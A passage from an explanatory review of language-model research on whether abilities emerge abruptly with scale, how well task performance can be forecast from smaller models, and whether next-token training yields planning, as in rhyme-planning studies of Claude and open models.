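Accuracy is also hard to forecast, even if the curve looks smooth once every model is on it. Predicting the 35 per cent in the table requires extrapolating $p$ from smaller models, and a small error in $p$ changes the prediction a lot. An estimate of 0.88 instead of 0.90 gives 28 per cent, and 0.92 gives 43. On an answer of 100 tokens, changing $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the prediction from 13 to 37 per cent. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved while accuracy stayed near zero or chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when accuracy would rise. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists thought the reply hadn't fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

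On some tasks, the quantity that improves smoothly may not measure the ability in question. In three of those six tasks, the model had to choose among given options. As the models grew, they gave higher probability to both the right option and the wrong ones, so their loss fell even though they were no better at choosing. At a certain scale the two probabilities separated, and accuracy rose.

Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained on all three tasks they checked. Schaeffer and colleagues fairly reply that such metrics can also produce abrupt jumps. BLEU, a common one, compares runs of up to four words with a reference answer, and can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because the answer has no run of four. This accounts for some of the jumps but not all of them. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found are harder to explain this way,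 since they remained under the Brier score.

### Models of one size that succeed or fail

Most graphs in this dispute show one model at each size. A number called the seed determines the random parameters a model starts training with and the random order of its training text. Changing the seed gives a different model with the same design and data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to see how much this matters.

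In one experiment, researchers trained 200 networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with some help lining up the digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

Suppose that a successful network scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores 5, and that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent. The average score rises steadily with size, from 13.5 to 30.5 to 56 to 81.5. But a researcher who trains one network per size will most likely see scores of 5, 5, 90 and 90, and report a sudden jump between the second and third sizes. With different random seeds, the jump could appear elsewhere.

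Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the networks still fell into two groups, so exact-match scoring had not created the split. They also found one change that really was abrupt. No network with fewer than three layers could handle the longer sums, but some with three layers could. Networks had to be much larger before most of those at a given size succeeded, so a published graph may jump at a size far above the smallest one capable of the task.

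Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers partly retrained existing language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained each model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times per mixture. When MMLU made up a tenth of the mixture, the smaller models' MMLU scores split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 per cent, the level of guessing. All the larger models reached at least about that level. A model that scores near zero on a four-option test isn't answering in the expected form, so the split was largely between models that had relearned the format and models that hadn't. Relearning a format is a modest ability, and partly retrained models are not the same as models trained from scratch.

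Still, the split remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. The general training loss of the same kind of model formed a single smooth cluster across seeds, so a developer could not have used it to tell which models would answer the questions.

A third experiment, on grammar, shows how an average test score can hide differences between networks. Networks learned to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions, from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a cruder one based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule and applied it consistently. All the six-layer networks had the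 same training objective and data.

### A mechanism inside the network

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. Language models such as GPT use attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Early in training, a head may spread its weight roughly evenly over the text. A sparse pattern puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens, such as the one just before.

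The researchers used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten training runs from different seeds, with 154 saved copies per run. They tested simple skills:

- repeating a string of numbers given earlier in the prompt;
- completing a word fragment that had appeared before;
- continuing a numbered list;
- working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

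Across the saved copies of each model, the point at which the correct next token first became the most probable one varied between seeds, and some small models never reached it. Larger models reached it earlier on average, and all ten runs at 160 and at 410 million parameters learned to repeat the numbers. Because training stops after a fixed number of steps, an ability that larger models learn sooner will look like one that small models lack.

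The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Later in the 143,000-step training run, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so "sudden" here means within less than one per cent of the run. At the same time, some attention heads developed recognisable sparse patterns. In the number-repeating task, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

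To test whether the attention patterns caused the change, the researchers took them from the copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier copy unchanged. Inserting the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The researchers chose those heads because they had the largest effects on the same prompt, which makes the result look stronger than it otherwise would. Still, the experiment shows that the rest of the earlier network could nearly do the task and lacked only the attention patterns.

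They then trained small networks on artificial puzzles whose correct pattern they knew. In one, the network predicted rows of cells, where each cell was determined by three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the networks' attention towards the right cells, they learned almost immediately. The rule behind the cells and the next-token objective were the same for short rows and long ones, so a reviewer could not have used either to predict which puzzle the network would learn.

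This mechanism may also reconcile the two sides. Ganguli and colleagues contrasted the smooth fall in overall loss with jumps on single tasks. Models learned to solve different prompts for the same copying skill at different times, so many abrupt gains could add up to that smooth fall. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support this explanation, but all their Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters and the skills were elementary. Nobody has shown that a model learns to find software vulnerabilities in the same way.

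### Forecasting the moment of emergence

If an ability depends on an internal pattern that forms earlier, someone watching for the pattern could predict the ability before it appears. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) reports doing this for induction, the skill of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction needs an attention head that attends to the previous token, and that head forms first.

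Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, which is about 15 per cent of the steps taken to acquire induction. The networks whose heads formed first were nearly always the first to acquire induction. Training loss could rank the networks equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way. Howe used half of the seeds to set the forecast and predicted a 300-step interval for each of the other 15 networks. All 15 acquired induction within their intervals.

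The method also did well when Howe fixed the rule before testing. It was right for all ten networks with a different width and less repetition in their training text, and for nine of ten trained on another artificial language. It gave no false alarms on networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction.

Howe then looked for conditions that would break the rule and found two. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the head formed in all ten networks that could never learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm every time. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well as the head removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, more than doubled the delay between the warning and the appearance of induction. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, under which induction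 should appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the warning. This version was right for all five networks tested at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. A warning at step 5,500 would give an interval nearly 1,400 steps wide, while the full range across the original 30 networks was only 1,750 steps.

This evidence does not fully support the paper's title. Howe tested one ability with a known precursor, in two-layer networks on a single consumer graphics card, and recorded the predictions in the project's own public files rather than with an outside registry. Howe acknowledges most of this in the paper and says the results do not establish that the method works on frontier models. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that worry safety researchers. The method also predicts only when a model will acquire a skill that someone has already named, so researchers can't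 use it to anticipate skills that nobody thought to look for.

The head was also present before the skill in two sets of public models, Pythia and two generations of the Allen Institute's OLMo. Forecasts for individual seeds could perhaps be tested independently on public models. Howe argues that they can't be, because each configuration has only one run, but Baherwani and colleagues used ten Pythia runs at each size. The main obstacle would be the spacing of the saved copies, because induction appeared between one copy and the next in the Pythia models Howe examined.

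### What would settle the dispute

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps and not others. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanism. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to. The dispute therefore has to be settled separately for each ability.

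Researchers could settle whether a particular ability appears suddenly by measuring how the chance that a newly trained model has it changes with model size. They would choose the task and the scoring in advance, including a continuous measure of how strongly the model prefers right answers to wrong ones. They might train 20 models from different random seeds at each of ten closely spaced sizes, all on the same text, and test them with enough questions to detect an accuracy of a tenth of a per cent. Before training the five larger sizes, they would publish a forecast based on the five smaller ones.

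If the seeds gave similar results, the continuous measure rose steadily and the forecast of whole-answer accuracy was correct, the ability would only seem to appear suddenly. If the seeds split into successes and failures and the share of successes grew gradually, Zhao and colleagues would be right about that ability. The strongest form of the original claim would hold only if nearly every seed failed at one size and nearly every seed succeeded at the next, the continuous measure showed the same jump, and the forecast had missed it.

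That experiment takes 200 training runs, so researchers can do it only with small models. Developers of frontier models usually have one full-scale run to study, so the available test is to compare a forecast published before training with the score measured afterwards.

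## Whether performance on a given task can be forecast before training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's results, and the final loss closely matched it. The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

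The coding forecast covered only part of the test. OpenAI fitted this formula:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

$C$ is the training computation, $\mathbb{E}_P$ is an average over a set of problems $P$, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are fitted constants. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. Taking logarithms makes the average depend heavily on the problems a model rarely solves. For example, the average of 90 and 10 per cent is 50 per cent, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 30 per cent.

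A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It reports very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate ones for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

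A forecast across a thousandfold increase in computation is impressive, and OpenAI recorded it before training finished. But the forecast excluded problems that every smaller model fails, which are the hardest to predict.

OpenAI also described a task that remained hard to forecast. In "hindsight neglect", a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing £50 and a 10 per cent chance of winning £10 loses £44 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the person happened to win. In the prompt's worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question the outcome doesn't match the quality of the bet. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse at this task. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from those models would have predicted that it would fail.

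### From computation to loss to accuracy

OpenAI's coding forecast predicted the pass rate directly from computation. Many later researchers have first predicted a loss from the sizes of the model and its training data, then used that loss to predict accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. Training all 16 took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for the two large models.

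The loss they predicted was specific to each test. It is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They extrapolated it with the usual scaling formula for parameters and tokens, then converted it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

$L$ is the loss on the test, and $a$, $b$, $k$ and $L_0$ are fitted constants. A model with a high loss scores near chance, and a model with a very low loss scores near 100 per cent. $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between these two levels.

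Errors in predicting the loss matter most where this curve is steep. Suppose that a test has four options per question, so that guessing scores 25 per cent, and that the fitted constants are $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.25$, $k = -10$ and $L_0 = 0.8$. The last column shows the forecast if the predicted loss is 0.05 too high:

| Actual loss on the test | Actual accuracy | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
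| 0.80 | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| 0.40 | 98.7% | 97.8% |

The conversion into accuracy can also introduce errors of its own. If every small model in this example had a loss above 1.2, their true accuracies would all lie between 25 and 26.3 per cent. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so nobody could tell from these models where accuracy would begin to rise.

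Bhagia and colleagues predicted a model's loss on each task, then used it to predict accuracy, and found errors in both steps. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, was within 0.9 per cent of the actual value, but the predicted accuracy was off by 7.8 per cent of its actual value. On CommonsenseQA, the loss was off by 18.5 per cent and the accuracy by 4.7 per cent. Across eight multiple-choice tests, the average error in accuracy was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the tests, including MMLU, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points. When the researchers predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, without first predicting loss, the average error exceeded 30 points.

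These are good results for so little computation, though the researchers chose favourable conditions. They left out two tests with noisy scores. They also counted the answer whose text had the lowest loss as the model's choice, instead of asking the model to name option A, B, C or D, because models can't do that until they have several billion parameters. Even the largest of the 16 small models could not have supported a forecast in the lettered format, which many people use.

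*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests to the probability models assign to wrong answers. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 2 to 4 per cent while that of a wrong answer rises from 1 to 5 per cent. The loss on the right answer falls by 0.693, but the model now chooses the wrong answer.

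A loss that takes the wrong answers into account can improve some forecasts and worsen others. When Bhagia and colleagues tried one, their error in forecasting the larger model's OpenBookQA score fell from 7.8 to 0.2 per cent, but their error on MMLU rose from 0.7 to 20.2 per cent. A forecaster who doesn't yet have the large model's score can't be sure which loss to use. They also found that forecasts tended to be worse on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more near the end of its training, so those fluctuations can serve as a warning.

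The gap in computation between the small models and the target also limits these forecasts. The largest of the 16 models used about a two-hundredth of the computation of the 13-billion-parameter target, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit for pass rates on the benchmark it examined. Forecasts were useful if they included models that used at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

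### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined a wider range of tests. They took results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks and checked how performance on each changed as the models' loss fell. They counted a task as predictable if the results closely fitted this formula:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

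If we plot performance on a task, $y$, against $e^{cx}$, where $x$ is the loss on held-out text and $c$ is a fitted constant, the points should lie near a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, behaved this way. On the others, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising steeply.

The 39 per cent figure is not a success rate for forecasts, because the researchers sorted curves by shape after all the models had been trained. They also give no numerical cutoff for a close fit. They count tasks with a flat stretch and a steep rise as irregular, though Bhagia and colleagues use an S-shaped curve meant for that pattern. A forecaster might do well on such a task if the small models had already reached the rise. But a curve that fits existing models can still fail to predict the next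 model's performance.

The pattern also changed easily with the set-up, which is more worrying for a validator. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. Both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss. On another test, changing the held-out text reversed which training collection looked better.

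Researchers comparing two studies found that performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down with scale in one and followed a smooth curve in the other. The studies differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. The researchers left out another test because the software used by one of the studies had contained wrong answers for it. A validator who receives a forecast therefore needs to know the name of the test, the prompt, the answer format, the scoring software and the text used to measure the loss.

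### Trends that reverse

Performance on some tasks gets worse as models get better at predicting text, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports a public contest to find examples. The organisers received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, after testing entries on models that the entrants couldn't see. They suspected that text prediction trains models to behave badly on some tasks. This is close to the idea behind McCoy's cipher experiments, that a model favours likely text even when the instructions call for something else.

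In one of the winning tasks, the prompt gives a familiar symbol or expression a new meaning. For example, one prompt tells the model to treat numbers as text, without calculating, and asks for the first digit of "998+109". The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum anyway gets 1,107 and answers 1. Smaller models are less likely to make this mistake, partly because they are worse at arithmetic.

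Other falling curves turn upwards again, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose on six tasks, and rose throughout on one. The other four, including the one with redefined symbols, still showed inverse scaling. Extending the contest's curves to PaLM would have wrongly predicted further decline on seven of the 11 tasks.

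One of the six U-shaped tasks asks a model to copy a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. One example contains "prios" instead of "priors", and larger models tend to correct it. PaLM's performance eventually recovered, but its largest model still performed no better than its smallest, or about the same. A bank would have the same problem if it used a model to copy misspelt names from identity documents.

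Wei and colleagues speculate that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In their account, a small model can do neither task, a medium-sized one does the easier task, and a large one can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. They also found that adding a single worked example to the prompt turned the four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped curves. A forecast that is correct for one prompt can therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and task.

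### Getting a signal from models that still fail

Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores at the level of guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with this by training weak models further on solved examples of the task. This fine-tuning brings out an ability in models that can't yet show it from a prompt alone. The more examples the researchers used, the weaker the model that could begin to do the task. They described the relationship with this formula:

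$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$D$ is the number of examples used in fine-tuning, $E$ is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when a model will do the task without fine-tuning. In a hypothetical case, scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.3 with 8,000 examples, 2.2 with 2,000 and 2.1 with 500. If $\alpha$ is 1, the curve predicts that a model given five examples in its prompt will need a loss of about 1.77 to begin scoring above guessing.

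Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual value on all four tests. On MMLU, they could make such predictions with up to 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model needed. The factor was up to 3.9 on a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 and 2.3 on the other two tests.

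Snell and colleagues note that their fourfold lead is far shorter than the thousandfold lead in the GPT-4 report. But OpenAI was forecasting performance on problems that its small models sometimes solved, while Snell's team was trying to predict when models would stop failing.

They also made a forecast they couldn't check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They used fine-tuned versions to predict that a Llama 2 model would begin to solve the problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, and its loss was only about 0.15 above the predicted threshold. An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss can therefore greatly change the predicted model size.

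Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get an early signal without changing the model by recording how well it predicts each token in solutions written by experts or stronger models. A model that can't solve a geometry problem might still rank the expert's next step among its five most likely continuations. If it does this more often as training proceeds, it is making progress that a right-or-wrong score can't yet detect. The researchers calculated 80 measures of this kind, some giving extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is unsure.

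Researchers tested a forecasting method on saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Using only the first 80,000 of 1.4 million training steps, they forecast the model's final accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from ordinary loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of computation. The method can't forecast performance before training, because the developer must already have started training the model.

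The average hides large differences between tests. On HellaSwag, the forecast from the new measure was off by 0.3 points and the forecast from the loss by 9.4. On an easier set of science questions, the errors were 4.9 and 0.1 points respectively. The new measure gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that all these accuracy forecasts come from one model's training run. A good forecast would now be most valuable on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as working through a software project, but they also acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on such tasks.

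### Forecasting the best score that developers will reach

A forecast can also describe what developers in general will achieve with a given amount of computation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses test results from thousands of models that developers had trained further after pretraining. For each amount of pretraining computation, it estimates a "capability boundary", the score that 98 per cent of models would not exceed. At $10^{24}$ operations, for example, the boundary is 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on difficult mathematics problems.

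To test whether the boundaries lasted, the researchers fitted them to models from one period, usually three months, and compared them with models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This doesn't mean that the forecast scores were within 2 points of the actual ones. Across all six tests, the share was off by an average of 2.2 points for the researchers' curve and 3.6 points for a constant boundary that ignored computation. Knowing the computation helped, but even the constant boundary looked fairly accurate on this measure.

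Mathematics was the main exception. In a related analysis that allowed for changes over time, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent for the earliest models to 94 per cent for the latest, so a forecast based on the early boundary would have badly underestimated later small models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, the boundary rose from 15 to 52 per cent.

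The comparison between periods also avoided predicting beyond the amounts of computation in the earlier data, so it tested the boundary one period ahead but not at larger scales. For a bank, the boundary is probably most useful as a check on a vendor's claims. A score well above it would give the bank a reason to investigate, since the score might reflect a real advance in training or the test questions might have been in the model's training data.

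### How small the experiments can be

All forecasts from small models assume that those models perform about as well as good training allows at their size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that this assumption often fails because researchers haven't searched hard enough for good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predicted losses on models with up to 268 million.

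Four combinations of settings per model size showed no scaling law, 64 showed an imprecise one, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were much more sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. The search is still feasible, because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

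The forecasts extended to models about eight times the size of the largest one used to fit them, and became unreliable beyond that. Separate laws fitted to independent samples of 128 runs agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the lowest achievable loss.

A comparison of two ways of arranging a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range, depended on what was assumed about the lowest possible loss. The older design appeared to win eventually if each design could have its own limit, but the newer one stayed ahead if both had the same limit. Results from the small models were not enough to determine which assumption was right, though the newer design did better at the sizes tested.

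The 2026 paper gives an optimistic assessment of using small models to choose between network designs, but it forecasts loss, not accuracy on tasks. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models trained on the same data have similar abilities at the same loss. They say small experiments can predict large-scale results only to a limited extent when a developer changes the data.

### What a forecaster has to name in advance

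These methods differ in what someone must supply before making a forecast:

| Work | What it forecasts | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pass rate on coding problems | Problems that smaller models sometimes solve, with automatic checks |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy on multiple-choice tests | Questions with correct answers |
| Snell and colleagues | The loss at which models stop guessing | A test and solved examples for fine-tuning |
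| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in training | A test and written solutions |
| Zhang and colleagues | The best scores for a given amount of computation | A test that many models have already taken |
| Lourie and colleagues (2026) | Loss | Held-out text |

Researchers can forecast a model's loss without naming a task, but they can't tell from that forecast which tasks the model will be able to do. They can forecast an ability only if someone has already thought of it and written a test for it. Better curves would reduce the errors in these forecasts, but researchers would still need a test for each ability.

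If abilities tend to improve together, progress on known tests gives some reason to expect progress on untested tasks. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this, since three underlying factors accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores across their tests. But only one of the three clearly rose with computation, and the finding covers only tasks for which people had written tests. A general trend can also be a poor guide to any one task. For example, the largest GPT-3 model could remove stray characters from most words but could almost never restore a word spelled backwards.

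Researchers can also add to the list of named tasks. The inverse scaling contest did this by paying outsiders to look for failures, and its winners included tasks that ordinary benchmarks would probably have missed. But the entrants found these failures by testing existing models. A bank with a good set of complaints and summaries can ask for a forecast of how well next year's model will summarise complaints, but not for a forecast of an unexpected use that its staff will discover after the model arrives.

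## Whether predicting one token at a time produces planning

Planning is an ability that people did think to name in advance, and the next-token objective seems to imply that models will lack it. Training scores a model on one token at a time, so the model should learn to look one token ahead and improvise the rest. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a growing belief that such a model is only an "impressive improv artist". Before they looked inside Claude, Anthropic's researchers guessed that it wrote rhyming verse word by word without much forethought. If this inference from objective to ability were sound, the form of the objective would limit what a model can compute, and a reviewer could work out that limit from the formula.

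*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a testable definition of planning. A model plans if it internally represents a later token before generating it and that representation influences the tokens leading up to it. It improvises if it instead chooses each token as it comes.

### How later losses change earlier computation

Sometimes the next token depends on a later one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example "Someone who handles financial records is", which probably continues "an accountant". A model has no basis for giving "an" a higher probability than "a" unless something in it already favours "accountant". So even the loss on a single token can reward a model for anticipating the token after it.

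Training also rewards preparation for tokens much further on. A transformer computes a set of internal values at each position in the text, and its attention heads let later positions draw on them. If storing something at the third token would improve the prediction of the tenth, backpropagation picks this up and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a double sum:

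$$\nabla_\theta\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$. The parameters are the same at every position, but the formula separates their effects by position. Terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while terms with $j>i$ change what the network computes at position $i$ to improve its prediction at the later position $j$. A passage of 64 tokens has 64 terms with $j=i$ and 2,016 with $j>i$, though many of the latter may be tiny.

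Training can therefore lead a network to compute something irrelevant to its current prediction because it will be useful later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. But work done for the current prediction may also happen to be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs. To measure the difference, they trained "myopic" models, deleting every term with $j>i$ from the updates.

The first experiment used an artificial task that a small network can hardly do without preparing. At each step the network receives a random number and a switch. If the switch is off, it only has to repeat the number. If the switch is on, it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten, take the sines and add them up, which is hard for a two-layer network to do in one step. If the network has already computed and stored one sine at each step, it only has to add them. When the switch was on 1 per cent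 of the time, about 90 per cent of the stored sines went unused, yet the normally trained network still learned to store them. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

Preparation mattered much less on ordinary English. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing the earlier text, using only breadcrumbs. In the Pythia family, the gap grew with size, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so larger models seem to rely more on preparation. But the training passages were only 64 tokens long, perhaps 50 words, which leaves little room for anything people would normally call a plan.

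*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation, this time for Google's Gemma 2. The researchers trained a simple readout on the model's internal values to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Pre-cached features contributed less to those predictions than features that helped predict the immediate next token. But this result is an average over general text. Most sentences require little planning, so a model could produce them without it and still plan when the text requires it.

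### A board inside a model of moves

Games are a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what a good predictor would have to keep track of. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and a disc changes colour when a move traps it between two of the opponent's. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) recounts how Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of moves and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board.

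A list of Othello moves shows where discs were placed, but not what colour they are now. A game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. If it opens with d3 and c5, Black may play d6 next, because White's move turned the disc on d5 white and Black can now trap it. If it opens with d3 and c3, the disc on d5 is still black and d6 is illegal. Neither sequence includes d5, so a model that reliably predicts legal moves has to work out the colour of that disc. It could memorise a few openings instead, but not the huge number of positions that arise later in a game.

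Nanda and colleagues (2023) then showed that the model represents the board in a simple, linear form, and that researchers can change the model's behavior by editing this representation. So a model trained only on sequences learned to compute the state of the board, which nobody had described to it.

However, representing the current board is not the same as planning future moves. Ma and Rui cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found evidence of look-ahead inside a network that plays chess. Both networks learned a single game with fixed rules, which is very different from ordinary language.

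### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of 30 million features, internal signals that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. They traced which features in the substitute led to an output, then tested the explanation by changing those features in the real model.

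Researchers asked a language model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a word that fit both the rhyme and the sense only when it reached the end of the line.

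Those features might have had no influence on the line, so the intervention is the more important evidence. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". It also changed the earlier words to fit that ending, leaving out the comparison that "like a" introduces. In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at each position in turn. This intervention worked only at the line break.

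The researchers then took a random sample of 25 poems and switched on the features for "rabbit" and "green". In 70 per cent of cases, the line ended with the inserted word. A poem about moonlight, for example, continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The original first lines made neither word a likely ending, so chance can't explain the figure. The count may not be strict, though, since one of the successes they print ends in "hare".

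Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised in the rest, or the method may have missed the plan. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The study is therefore good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but poor evidence of how often it does. It also can't show that next-token prediction produced the planning, because Claude had gone through post-training too.

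### The same question in open models

Three studies from 2026 repeated the rhyming test on models that anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that the Claude result rests on a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, using a simpler intervention. They averaged a model's internal values at the end of first lines that had one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times that difference at a single token usually changed the rhyme. With Gemma 2 9B, the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

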